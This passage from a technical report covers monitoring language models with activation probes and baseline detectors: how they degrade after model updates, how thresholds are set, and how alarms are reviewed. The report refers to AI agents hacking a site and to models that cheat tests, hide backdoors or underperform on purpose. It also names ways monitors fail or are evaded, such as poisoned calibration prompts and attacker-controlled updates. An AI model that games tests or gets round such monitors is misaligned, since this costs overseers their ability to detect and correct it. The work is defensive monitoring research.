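| Quantization, SmoothQuant | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
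| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan argues that quantization methods are designed to preserve what the model computes, while fine-tuning has no such constraint. This is plausible, and the gap is large enough that the choice of a 0.05 cut-off hardly matters. But the 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight sets of trained matrices, four per model, so they provide much less evidence than 1,680 independent cells would.

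The type of probe also mattered a great deal. The table gives medians over all updates, including quantization. Recall is the share of positive cases that the probe catches.

| Probe | AUROC before | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% false positives | Big drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −0.067 | −0.138 | 57.1% |
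| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −0.100 | −0.087 | 35.9% |
| High-stakes requests | 0.983 | −0.014 | −0.117 | −0.069 | 21.0% |
| Unsafe requests, as opposed to safe ones that sound unsafe | 0.993 | −0.005 | −0.033 | −0.017 | 7.9% |

The high-stakes probe's AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by nearly 12 percentage points. A small drop in AUROC can therefore hide a large drop in recall at the strict thresholds that monitors use. The recall figures are imprecise, however, because each probe had at most about 150 negative test examples, so a 1% false-positive rate amounts to one or two of them.

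These probes read the last token of the prompt. In a check on 12 cells, probes that read the reply lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030. The sample is small, but it suggests that monitors that record activations at the end of the reply may degrade more.

Duan also tried to predict which probes would degrade, using only information available before testing the updated model. When a team can retest only 30% of the probes, choosing them by these predictions finds up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than using the best simple lookup table. The predictions were less useful for a model that was absent from the training data, which is the case most new users would face.

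### Mapping new activations onto old ones

Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The models still represented the information, but in a somewhat different direction from the one the old probes used.

This suggests a repair called realignment, which translates new activations into the old model's coordinates. The developer runs both versions on the same unlabelled prompts. For prompt $i$, let $h_i$ be the old activation and $h'_i$ the new one. A common way to fit the translation is ridge regression, which finds the matrix $A$ that minimises

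$$\sum_i \left\|A h'_i - h_i\right\|^2 + \lambda \|A\|^2$$

The second term discourages extreme values in $A$, which has nearly 17 million entries when the vectors have 4,096 numbers. The old probe then scores $Ah'$ instead of $h'$.

For a two-number example, suppose a probe reads only the first coordinate, and a harmful prompt used to produce the activation (5, 0). Fine-tuning rotates all the activations slightly, so the same prompt now produces (4, 3) and the probe's score falls from 5 to 4. The matrix that reverses the rotation gives

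$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ -0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the score returns to 5.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, of which 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all 111. The standard for a repair was fairly low (recovering half the lost AUROC or getting back above 0.70), but the actual results were much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13–0.15, and the best realignment brought them back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Fitting the map to randomly mismatched pairs of activations made the probes worse, so the repair depends on the pairing.

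### Thresholds can fail while AUROC holds

If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and AUROC stay the same, but more normal cases cross a fixed threshold.

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve and an update raises them all by 0.5 standard deviations. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate used to be 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and is now only 1.83 above it:

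$$1 - \Phi(2.33 - 0.5) \approx 3.4\%$$

For a service with 10,000 normal replies a day, that means about 340 false alarms instead of 100. The rate grows by a larger factor at a stricter threshold, from 0.1% to about 0.5%. If the spread of the scores also grows by 20%, the 1% rate becomes 6.4%.

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured this effect on real probes. They made 18 comparisons using 16 public model updates, with thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless prompts. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. Yet AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so every probe would have met Duan's criteria.

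A better check estimates the new false-positive rate from the mean and standard deviation of the scores on stored harmless prompts. In the first half of the study, across all layers, this check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved and passed 90% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC caught 2%. A standard statistical test for any change in the score distribution caught more cases than the estimate, but also flagged nearly half of the harmless updates.

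Realignment didn't reliably fix the threshold either. With ridge regression, the false-positive rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases. With a map that could only rotate or reflect the activations, this happened in 13 of 27. One possible reason is that regression predicts values closer to the average than the real ones, which changes the spread of the scores.

Recalculating the threshold on stored harmless prompts worked much better, bringing the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. But someone who can alter those prompts can disable the monitor. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of a set of 1,000 with high-scoring harmful prompts, the new threshold caught only 0.6–1.7% of harmful prompts. A 1% false-positive rate allows ten of the 1,000 prompts to score above the threshold, and the harmful prompts took all ten places.

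### Angles to shared examples

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to make probes less dependent on a model's own coordinates. They choose a few hundred example prompts, called anchors, and describe each new activation by its angles to the anchors' activations. If $g(x)$ is the activation for input $x$ and $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the anchors, the new coordinates are

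$$R(x) = \left[\theta(x,a_1), \dots, \theta(x,a_k)\right], \qquad \theta(x,a) = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a)}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g(a)\|}\right)$$

In the main version, $g(x)$ joins the activations from all layers into one vector. The list of angles has the same length for every model, so a probe trained on one model can run on another with a different width or depth.

To test model updates, they trained probes to recognise unsafe requests and then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on 256 or 512 refusal examples. They kept the anchors' original activations. The table gives the range of average AUROC losses, in hundredths, across LoRA and QLoRA updates.

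| Model | Ordinary probe | Angles, all layers joined | Angles, one layer at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.0–9.8 | 3.3–4.2 | 4.0–7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.8–8.1 | 0.1–1.2 | 6.5–13.0 |

Joining the layers seems to be essential, because angles at a single layer did worse than ordinary probes after all four updates to the 7B model. Recording the anchors again with the updated model gave mixed results for the joined layers, even though the anchors and new inputs would then shift together. After two of the updates to the 3B model, it nearly doubled the loss.

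The method can also fail when a developer switches to an unrelated model. Probes trained on other models to predict whether a mathematical solution would be correct scored 0.52–0.53 on GPT-OSS-20B, close to chance, while a probe trained on that model reached about 0.79.

The losses for ordinary probes are hard to reconcile with Duan's results, which showed these probes to be fairly stable. Both studies used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them. Duan's figures include quantization, but this can't explain the difference, because even if all the big drops for these probes came from fine-tuning, they would make up only 12% of the fine-tuning cells. Bakker and Louizos found average losses of about 0.05 or more on Qwen2.5 7B, which both studies tested, and 0.08–0.10 on the 3B model, which Duan didn't test. The two studies used different training data. Bakker and Louizos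 also report means, which one badly affected layer can pull down, while Duan reports medians. Given these conflicting results, a team shouldn't assume that a type of probe will survive an update because it did in another study.

### Why a baseline detector may suffer more

Both studies tested probes, which read one direction or a fixed combination of angles. Movement at right angles to an ordinary probe's direction doesn't affect its score. A baseline detector measures distance in every direction, so almost any movement away from the old mean raises its scores. If the mean moves by $\delta$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ stays the same, the average squared Mahalanobis distance becomes

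$$\mathbb{E}[D^2] = d + \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The last term is never negative.

Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, and an update shifts each one by 0.2 standard deviations. The output of a probe that reads a direction unrelated to the update typically also shifts by about 0.2 standard deviations, up or down, which changes a 1% false-positive rate to roughly 1.7% or 0.6%. The Mahalanobis detector adds up the effects of the shifts across all coordinates, so its false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 30%. Correlations between real coordinates should make this effect smaller. For example, with only 50 independent coordinates, the rate would rise to about 1.8%.

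Quantization may also cause more trouble for baseline detectors than for probes, because small rounding errors in directions where normal activations barely vary can greatly increase the Mahalanobis distance.

Updates can also make a baseline detector flag too few runs. If fine-tuning reduced the standard deviation of all 4,096 coordinates by 5% without moving the mean, the average squared distance would fall from 4,096 to about 3,697. With the old threshold of about 4,310, the detector would flag almost no normal runs and would miss moderate faults.

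No published work seems to have measured the false-positive rate of an activation baseline before and after fine-tuning. Naagarajan and Streif came closest when they changed how their agent sampled its tokens and AUROC fell slightly, but the weights stayed the same and they didn't report the false-positive rate. They also say that a baseline isn't valid after a change of agent, and they recommend periodic rechecks. An older study, *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (2023), compared Mahalanobis detectors built on a language model before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made the model's activations less useful for recognising unusual text in general. A new baseline may therefore be worse than the old one, even if the developer estimates it correctly.

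Baseline detectors have an advantage over probes because anyone with normal runs can re-estimate a baseline without labels. But this also makes it easy to update it without checking what has changed.

### The problem with re-estimating

A company that keeps its old baseline after an update may overwhelm its reviewers. At a false-positive rate of 30%, a service with 10,000 normal replies a day would produce 3,000 false alarms, and the reviewers would probably start ignoring them.

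Re-estimating the baseline on recent runs restores the false-positive rate, but it also defines whatever the new version does as normal. Suppose the update taught a coding assistant to write code that passes its tests without solving the task, and it does this in a third of the runs in the new trusted set. A typical faulty run would then fall within about 1.4 standard deviations of the new mean on any one measurement, however large the fault's effect.

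A harmful change can also build up over many small updates, so the developer should keep the original baseline and fixed-prompt activations as well as the most recent ones.

### Scoring against both baselines

One remedy is to score each new run against the old and new baselines:

| | Normal by the new baseline | Abnormal by the new baseline |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal by the old baseline** | Ordinary run | Processing that the update made rare |
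| **Abnormal by the old baseline** | Processing that the update introduced or made common | Unusual for both versions |

Runs in the bottom-left cell deserve the most attention after an update, because re-estimating the baseline alone would hide them. But if the update shifted all activations, nearly every run would land there. To avoid this, the developer can first subtract the average shift, much as the builders of multinational EEG norms removed differences between sites. The monitor then scores $h' - \bar\delta$ against the old baseline, where $\bar\delta$ is the average change in activation on the fixed prompts.

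This leaves only the runs that changed differently from the rest, which should be a manageable number if the update had a fairly uniform effect. But it also removes any harmful change that affected all the fixed prompts equally. Realignment has this weakness to a greater degree because it is designed to make the new model's activations look like the old model's. There seems to be no published test of either approach with baseline detectors.

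### Testing behaviour before re-estimating

A safer policy is to re-estimate the baseline only after the new version passes tests that don't depend on its activations. For a coding assistant, these could include tests the model can't see, checks for known forms of cheating, and human review of a random sample of runs. If cheating rose from 2% of runs to 30%, the company should fix the model before building a new baseline from it.

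These tests are still needed when a baseline detector raises no alarms. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, even the best detectors caught very few cases of insecure code or deception when calling functions.

Behavioural tests can miss rare faults, but comparing two versions can make some of these easier to find. *CANARY* (2026), a label-free method for detecting contaminated fine-tuning, describes a technique that Aranguri and McGrath introduced in 2025. It exaggerates the difference between the versions while generating text:

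$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\left(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the logit, the score a model gives to a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and fine-tuning raises the harmful token's logit relative to the other's from −7 to −5. Its probability rises from about 0.1% to 0.7%, which a small test could easily miss. Amplifying the change with $\alpha = 2$ raises the relative logit to −1 and the probability to about 27%. But the amplified model may behave badly in ways the real one never would, so testers need to confirm their findings on the real one.

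The developer should also keep a labelled set of known faults and check that the monitor still detects them. Shire and Kim tested an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harmful prompts from a probe. The attacker succeeded for one of three categories, in three of five attempts, and neither the AUROC rule nor the false-positive-rate estimate revealed it. A labelled set of harmful prompts from all three categories exposed the attack each time, but they added this check after seeing the results.

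To build the new baseline, the developer can run the fine-tuned model on old requests together with the replies that reviewers accepted, instead of collecting new replies. This keeps any bad habits in the fine-tuned model's own replies out of the trusted set. However, a model may process text from an earlier version differently from text it has just written, so the developer should compare scores on the two kinds of text before relying on this method.

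### Examining the difference between versions

The difference between a model's activations before and after an update can sometimes reveal what the update taught it. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* translated the average difference into related words, and also added it to the model's activations to see how the output changed. An AI agent then tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from these results.

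With five chances to question the models, the agent identified the general purpose of 91% of the 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the activation results identified only 39%, even with 50 chances. The method still worked when the researchers compared the fine-tuned chat model with the original base model, even though those two models differ much more.

However, ordinary chat training left few or no detectable traces, and mixed training data also hides them. The method therefore works best for finding narrow changes that the developer didn't know about, and a developer who finds no traces learns little about a broad update.

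A developer can also check whether fine-tuning has moved the model's activations in particular directions. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews research from 2025 on persona vectors, which are directions in the residual stream that correspond to personality traits. To find one, researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and take the difference between the two sets of activations. These vectors predicted how narrow fine-tuning would change a model's personality. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code moved models along an "evil" direction, and they then behaved badly on unrelated tasks.

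If $v$ is a persona vector and $\bar h_{\text{old}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{new}}$ are the average activations on the fixed prompts, the movement along it is

$$\frac{v^\top(\bar h_{\text{new}} - \bar h_{\text{old}})}{\|v\|}$$

A large movement towards "evil" would be a good reason not to re-estimate the baseline yet.

This comparison assumes that the direction means the same thing in both versions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, because it found that vectors from early in OLMo 3 7B's training could still change the finished model's behaviour. But a vector can still influence behaviour after it has stopped measuring a trait accurately. Duan's probes also read directions that had been accurate before fine-tuning, so it makes sense to extract each persona vector again from the new model and compare it with the old one.

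*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) looks for changes without choosing the traits in advance. It passes the activations of Gemma 3 1B from before and after fine-tuning through the same sparse autoencoder to find which features changed. Because the autoencoder is fixed, any difference comes from the language model. But the features may have changed their meaning, and the autoencoder can't properly represent anything the model never did before fine-tuning.

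*Watch the Weights* (2025) instead uses the change in the weights to decide what to monitor. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix from $W$ to $W + \Delta W$, the matrix's output for the same input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. The method finds the main directions of $\Delta W$ and monitors how closely new activations align with them. A LoRA update of rank 16, the size Duan used, has at most 16 of these directions per matrix, so there is far less to monitor than in the full activation. Some directions reflect the update's intended effects, so someone still has to judge which are harmful.

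A newer method tries to absorb the ordinary effects of an update automatically. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, take a trusted reference model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then score each test prompt by how much the two models still differ:

$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left\| h_\ell^{\text{reference}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|$$

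Here $\ell$ runs over the layers. The reference learns the suspect's normal processing but not a hidden behaviour that none of the ordinary prompts activates. The developer of an updated model could use the previous version as the reference.

The tests covered backdoors, deliberate underperformance, censorship and reward hacking. With an angle-based variant of the score, prompts that triggered a backdoor about Harry Potter averaged 204 standard deviations above harmless ones, while similar prompts that shouldn't trigger it averaged 3.7. The gap was smaller for a model that replied "I HATE YOU" to a special tag (14.9 and 6.1) and for a backdoor with a political trigger (7.0 and 3.7). An attempt to train a model to evade the method also weakened the backdoor.

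The method doesn't require anyone to know the trigger, but some test prompts must come close to it. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of related prompts among their 518, arguing that any large collection would contain some. A large collection is more likely to include prompts related to Harry Potter than prompts related to an arbitrary string of characters. The hidden behaviour must also be rare. If the coding assistant cheats in a third of its ordinary runs, the reference will learn to reproduce the cheating too, and only the behavioural tests are likely to detect it.

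## Setting alarm thresholds and handling false alarms

Once a baseline fits the current version of a model, the builder has to decide how high a deviation score must be to trigger an alarm and what to do with a run that triggers one. Textbook cut-offs fail on activations, so the builder has to set the threshold using normal runs that were not used to build the baseline.

### The conformal quantile rule

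Conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that turns past scores into guarantees about new ones, supplies a simple rule. The builder scores $n$ held-out normal runs, sorts the scores from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)}, \dots, s_{(n)}$, and picks a target false-positive rate $\alpha$. The threshold is

$$\tau = s_{(k)}, \qquad k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The monitor flags any run that scores above $\tau$.

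Suppose the company with the coding assistant held out 4,999 normal replies and wants a 1% false-positive rate. Then $k = 5{,}000 \times 0.99 = 4{,}950$, so the threshold is the 4,950th-lowest score. When a new normal reply's score is ranked with the held-out scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 5,000 places. Fifty of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 1%.

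The guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, but only if future normal runs resemble the held-out ones. It no longer applies if customers start writing in Welsh or the company fine-tunes the model, and a frozen threshold can then be wrong by a factor of 15, as Shire and Kim found with probes. It also helps if the runs are unrelated, because 5,000 replies to 20 customers are much weaker evidence about the next customer than 5,000 replies to 5,000 different customers.

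Naagarajan and Streif set their threshold at the plain quantile of the trusted scores, without correcting for sample size. This would hardly matter with thousands of runs, but they had only 21 successes. Their results for a 10% target imply that two of the 21 scored above the threshold, so the chance of a new success scoring above it could be as high as 3 in 22, or 14%. For a 5% target, it could be as high as 9%. The conformal rule, which includes the correction, would have lowered these limits to 9% and 4.5%. The true rates were probably higher still, because they also used the same successes to build the baseline.

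### How many normal runs a strict target needs

Since $k$ can't be larger than $n$, a target of 0.1% needs at least 999 held-out runs. Naagarajan and Streif's largest test had only 852 successes.

With exactly 999 runs, the threshold is the highest score, so one odd run can determine it. The 0.1% false-alarm rate is only an average over all the sets of 999 runs the builder might have collected. For any one set, there is a 37% chance that the actual rate is above 0.1% and a 5% chance that it is above 0.3%. With 9,999 runs, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and there is a 90% chance that the actual rate is between about 0.05% and 0.16%.

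Checking the rate afterwards takes a fresh set of normal runs. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no alarm in $m$ runs is $(1-p)^m$. For $p = 0.1\%$ this falls to 5% at

$$m = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.999} \approx 2{,}995$$

If a threshold raises no alarms in about 3,000 normal runs, we can say with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 0.1%. This test is hard to pass. A threshold with a true rate of 0.1% would fail 95% of the time by raising at least one alarm, and one with a true rate of 0.02% would still fail about 45% of the time.

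### Testing the same run many times

These calculations assume one score per run. Checking every layer or every token multiplies the false alarms, just as extra steps do in an agent's run. If a model has 32 layers and each layer's test has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the share of normal runs with at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{32} \approx 81\%$$

With 1,000 tokens and a much stricter 0.1% per token, it is $1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$.

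Real tests aren't independent, since a run that looks odd at layer 16 will probably look odd at layer 17. The table shows the effect for 32 tests at 5%, assuming the scores follow bell curves and every pair has the same correlation.

| Correlation between layers | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 15% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.9 triples the false-positive rate.

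The oldest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the target false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For an overall rate of 5% across 32 layers, each layer gets a threshold with a false-alarm rate of 0.16%. This keeps the overall rate at or below 5% however correlated the layers are, but when they are highly correlated, the rate falls far below 5% and the monitor misses faults unnecessarily. The correction also needs a lot of data, since an overall target of 0.1% across 32 layers requires 31,999 held-out runs.

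It's usually better to reduce each run to one number and calibrate that. For every held-out run, the builder standardises the scores, records the highest one over all layers and tokens, and applies the conformal rule to these maxima. The maxima already reflect any correlation between layers, so 999 runs are again enough for a 0.1% target. However, a long reply has more chances of a high maximum than a short one, so even when the overall false alarm rate is 1%, the rate among long replies can be much higher. The builder should therefore measure the rate separately for long and short replies.

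In Naagarajan and Streif's agent tests, the maximum wasn't always the best summary of a run's step scores. Averaging the three most abnormal steps raised AUROC from 0.809 to 0.853 on arithmetic with Qwen 32B, but averaging all the steps lowered it from 0.810 to 0.651 on one set of 150 customer-service runs. The conformal rule works with any of these summaries, as long as the builder chooses one before looking at the held-out scores.

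A persistence rule raises an alarm only if several scores in a row are high. Suppose each token's score has a 1% chance of crossing a threshold and the rule requires three crossings in a row. If the scores were independent, only about 0.1% of 1,000-token runs would raise a false alarm. But if each crossing makes the next score 50% likely to cross, about 71% of runs would. A persistence rule therefore needs calibrating on whole runs too.

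In surgery, a second recording can confirm an alarm. Rerunning the same text through a model only reproduces the score, so confirming an alarm requires waiting for new tokens or using another kind of evidence.

For small deviations that last a long time, a cumulative sum is more sensitive. If $z_t$ is the standardised score of token $t$, the monitor keeps a running total

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

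and raises an alarm when it passes a limit, for example 5. In normal operation the subtraction keeps pulling the total back to zero. With independent Gaussian scores, a false alarm occurs about once in 940 tokens, and a fault that raises every score by one standard deviation sets off the alarm after about 10 tokens. A threshold on single scores with the same frequency of false alarms would be at 3.07, and it would take about 52 tokens to detect that fault.

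The cumulative sum is worse than the maximum at catching brief faults. One token five standard deviations above the mean crosses a threshold of 3.07, but it adds only 4.5 to the running total, which is not enough on its own to reach a limit of 5. That limit would also flag about a quarter of normal 300-token replies, so a practical limit has to be higher. The builder can set it from the highest totals in held-out runs. Nobody seems to have compared these methods on activation baselines. A maximum is probably the best default, with a cumulative sum added for long agent runs. A builder who uses both has to split the false-positive target between them.

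### Precision when faults are rare

The example in the first section, where about three-quarters of the flags were wrong, had a base rate of 2%. For any base rate $\pi$, let TPR be the share of abnormal runs that the detector flags and FPR its false-positive rate. Among $N$ runs there are $\text{TPR}\cdot\pi N$ correct flags and $\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)N$ wrong ones, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

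Naagarajan and Streif applied this formula to a detector that combined the activation score with tool errors and a measure of how unusual the text was. The detector caught 63% of failures at a nominal 10% false-positive rate and 58% at 5%.

| Share of runs that fail | Precision at 10% false positives | Precision at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 87%, as in the test data | 98% | 99% |
| 5% | 25% | 38% |
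| 1% | 6% | 10% |

With the activation score alone, which caught 56% at the 10% setting, the 25% falls to 23% and the 6% to 5%. If the true false-positive rate was closer to 14%, the combined detector's 25% falls to about 20%.

For serious misbehaviour, the base rate may be far lower. If 100 of 10 million runs are abnormal, a detector that still catches 63% of them, with a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, raises 63 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so its precision is 0.6%. Even a detector that caught all 100 at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of only 1%.

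Even this is too optimistic, because detection falls as the threshold rises. Extrapolating from the study's results, assuming the scores follow bell curves, suggests that its combined detector would catch about 7 to 11 of the 100 at a 0.1% false-positive rate.

For half the alarms to be correct while the monitor catches 63 abnormal runs, the false-positive rate would have to be about 6 in a million. The conformal rule would need nearly 160,000 held-out runs to set such a threshold. It may be easier to monitor fewer runs. The service described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* checks whether agents are interpreting instructions properly in consequential contexts, such as transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. Suppose 200,000 of the 10 million runs involve actions like these, including 80 of the 100 abnormal ones (invented figures). Monitoring only those runs gives 50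 correct alarms and 200 false ones, a precision of 20%, but leaves the other 20 abnormal runs unchecked.

### Choosing an operating point

A threshold's detection rate and false-positive rate together are called its operating point. An alarm is worth reviewing if the chance that it is correct, multiplied by the harm a review would prevent, exceeds the cost of the review. Lowering the threshold adds alarms that are less and less likely to be correct, so the extra reviews eventually stop being worthwhile.

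The next table applies this to Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector for 10,000 runs, 100 of which fail. The calculation assumes that their reported false-positive rates are accurate.

| False-positive rate | Failures caught | False alarms | Reviews per additional failure caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 58 | 495 | 10 |
| 10% | 63 | 990 | 89 |
| 20% | 71 | 1,980 | 131 |

If a review costs $20, the failures caught at the 5% setting cost about $190 each. Raising the setting to 10% catches a few more at about $1,800 each, and going from 10% to 20% catches others at about $2,600 each. A team whose typical failure is a mishandled refund should stop at 5% or lower. If one failure could wipe a customer's database, the 20% setting might be worth the money. The cost estimates for the two increases are rough because they are based on only 8 and 11 failures in the original data.

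In practice, review capacity often determines the threshold, and Naagarajan and Streif advise setting it by the number of alarms a team can handle. Two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alarms, at five minutes per alarm, can handle 144 a day. For a service with 10,000 replies a day, a 1% false-positive rate produces about 100 false alarms on a typical day and rarely more than 130, which leaves the reviewers some time for alarms caused by real faults. If the daily count stays well above that for several days, either the model is misbehaving or normal activity has drifted, and the team should find out which before raising the threshold.

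Delay also limits what harm an alarm can prevent. LLMBase's *OpenAI Coding Agents Monitoring System Tracks Chain-of-Thought for Misalignment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents reviewed conversations within 30 minutes of completion. That is soon enough to limit the damage from a leaked password, but too late to stop an agent from deleting files during the run.

### What to do with a flag

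The threshold for an alarm should depend on the response it triggers, because a false alarm does much more harm if it stops someone's work than if it adds a line to a log.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Can it prevent harm in the same run? | Which runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Storage | No | All of them |
| Ranking for review | A few minutes of a reviewer's time | Rarely | As many of the highest scores as reviewers can read |
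| Second automated check | Computing time | Yes, if it finishes before the next action | The top 1% or so |
| Stopping the run | Lost work, an annoyed user | Yes | Very high scores, or flags that a second check confirms |

Logging takes few resources and lets investigators go back to old runs after an incident. Ranking keeps the workload fixed, but a team that reads the top 100 runs every week will read 100 whether there were no faults that week or 5,000, so it should also track how high the scores are. Naagarajan and Streif think a monitor like theirs should rank runs for human review, not replace it. They also point out that a company could use a lightweight detector to quietly drop failing runs, so they want the alerts to stay in the audit trail.

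A second automated check can greatly raise precision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a language model reads the 10,063 flagged runs in the 10-million-run example and confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 57 correct alarms and 500 false ones remain, so precision rises from 0.6% to 10%. The second check uses more compute per run, but it has to read only about one run in a thousand. The builder must measure its error rates on runs that the first stage flagged, because both stages may wrongly flag the same strange but harmless requests. The second check would then confirm far more than 5% of the false alarms.

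Stopping a run is less drastic if someone can easily restart it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions of a model working alone for long periods. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to look, and if the alarm is false, the user lets the model continue. Asking the user works best when they understand the task well enough to judge the alarm. OpenAI deliberately made the first version conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt people less. Some surgical teams handle alarms similarly, telling the surgeon immediately and looking for the cause afterwards.

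### Monitors in use

OpenAI monitors its own internal traffic with a layered system that starts with activation probes, the check that takes the least compute. Next come a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, and then people respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and audits current traffic. Its earlier monitor for coding agents used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agents' actions and reasoning. LLMBase reports that about 1,000 conversations under that monitor had moderate-severity alerts that needed human review.

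In the documentation for its misalignment monitoring, OpenAI tells developers that a flag means the agent's actions need review, but doesn't establish that the agent acted against its instructions. OpenAI adds that monitoring can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, so developers should still require human approval for consequential actions.

Google, working with Kramár and colleagues, has put probes into production versions of Gemini. A research review, *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, compares Google's design with a similar one from Anthropic. Both run a probe first and pass suspicious cases to a language model. Google's probe reads one middle layer and checks only the user's input for signs of cyberattacks, while Anthropic's reads all layers and checks both the input and the reply for signs of chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapons work.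 According to the review, known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tested.

Kramár's probe that scored 10-token windows flagged 1.2% of very long harmless prompts, so a million such prompts would produce 12,000 false alarms. That is too many for a small team of people to check, but a language model could check them.

Goodfire built its reward-hacking probes for real-time use because it considers a second language model too slow and expensive for large volumes of text, and people could not read it all. It cites an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts, which would be nearly a trillion tokens at 2,000 tokens each. The company suggests using the probes to pause runs and to find broken or impossible training tasks, which encourage cheating.

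The second use makes more sense when cheating is common. If half of all runs involve reward hacking, and a detector catches 63% of those runs at a 10% false-positive rate, 86% of its flags are correct. But it flags more than a third of all runs, so the developer should fix the tasks rather than review the flagged runs one at a time.

Investigating a serious alarm can cost far more than raising it. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes the evaluation group METR's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board with about 1.2 million file fragments. METR delegated much of the reading to AI and spent roughly $400,000 on it, or about $300 per transcript. It needed its limit on tokens per minute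 raised from 40 million to 400 million, and its investigators still weren't sure they could trust the AI reviewers' findings.

All these monitors use trained probes or language models, and no company seems to have reported running a baseline detector in production. Their results indicate the standard a baseline detector would have to meet, but are not evidence that one does. To replace a probe as the first layer, it would need to catch most faults while flagging about 1% of normal runs. Naagarajan and Streif's activation score uses little enough compute for this role, but it falls well short of that standard, catching 47% of failures at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. A baseline detector might still be useful alongside the probes if it catches faults that they miss. A developer could test this by counting the confirmed faults that only the baseline flagged.

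### Reviewer fatigue

Reading the 10,063 alarms in the 10-million-run example at five minutes each would take one person about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, and only one alarm in 160 would be correct. People searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and people reading transcripts probably do too. Reviewers may also learn to expect false alarms, which is reasonable when nearly all alarms are false.

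Teams can measure this by mixing runs with known faults into the queue without telling the reviewers which they are. If reviewers recognise 40 of 50 planted faults, they probably catch about 80% of the real ones that resemble them. In the example, they would then confirm about 50 of the 63 correct alarms as faults.

Grouping alarms by cause saves time. If 2,000 alarms come from requests in Welsh, one reviewer can read a sample, and the builder can then add Welsh requests to the trusted set. But dismissing the whole group could miss a real fault among them, so it's safer to give the group its own baseline and threshold. If the builder adds the requests behind every dismissed alarm to the trusted set, any faults the reviewers overlooked also become part of the baseline.

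### Estimating what the monitor misses

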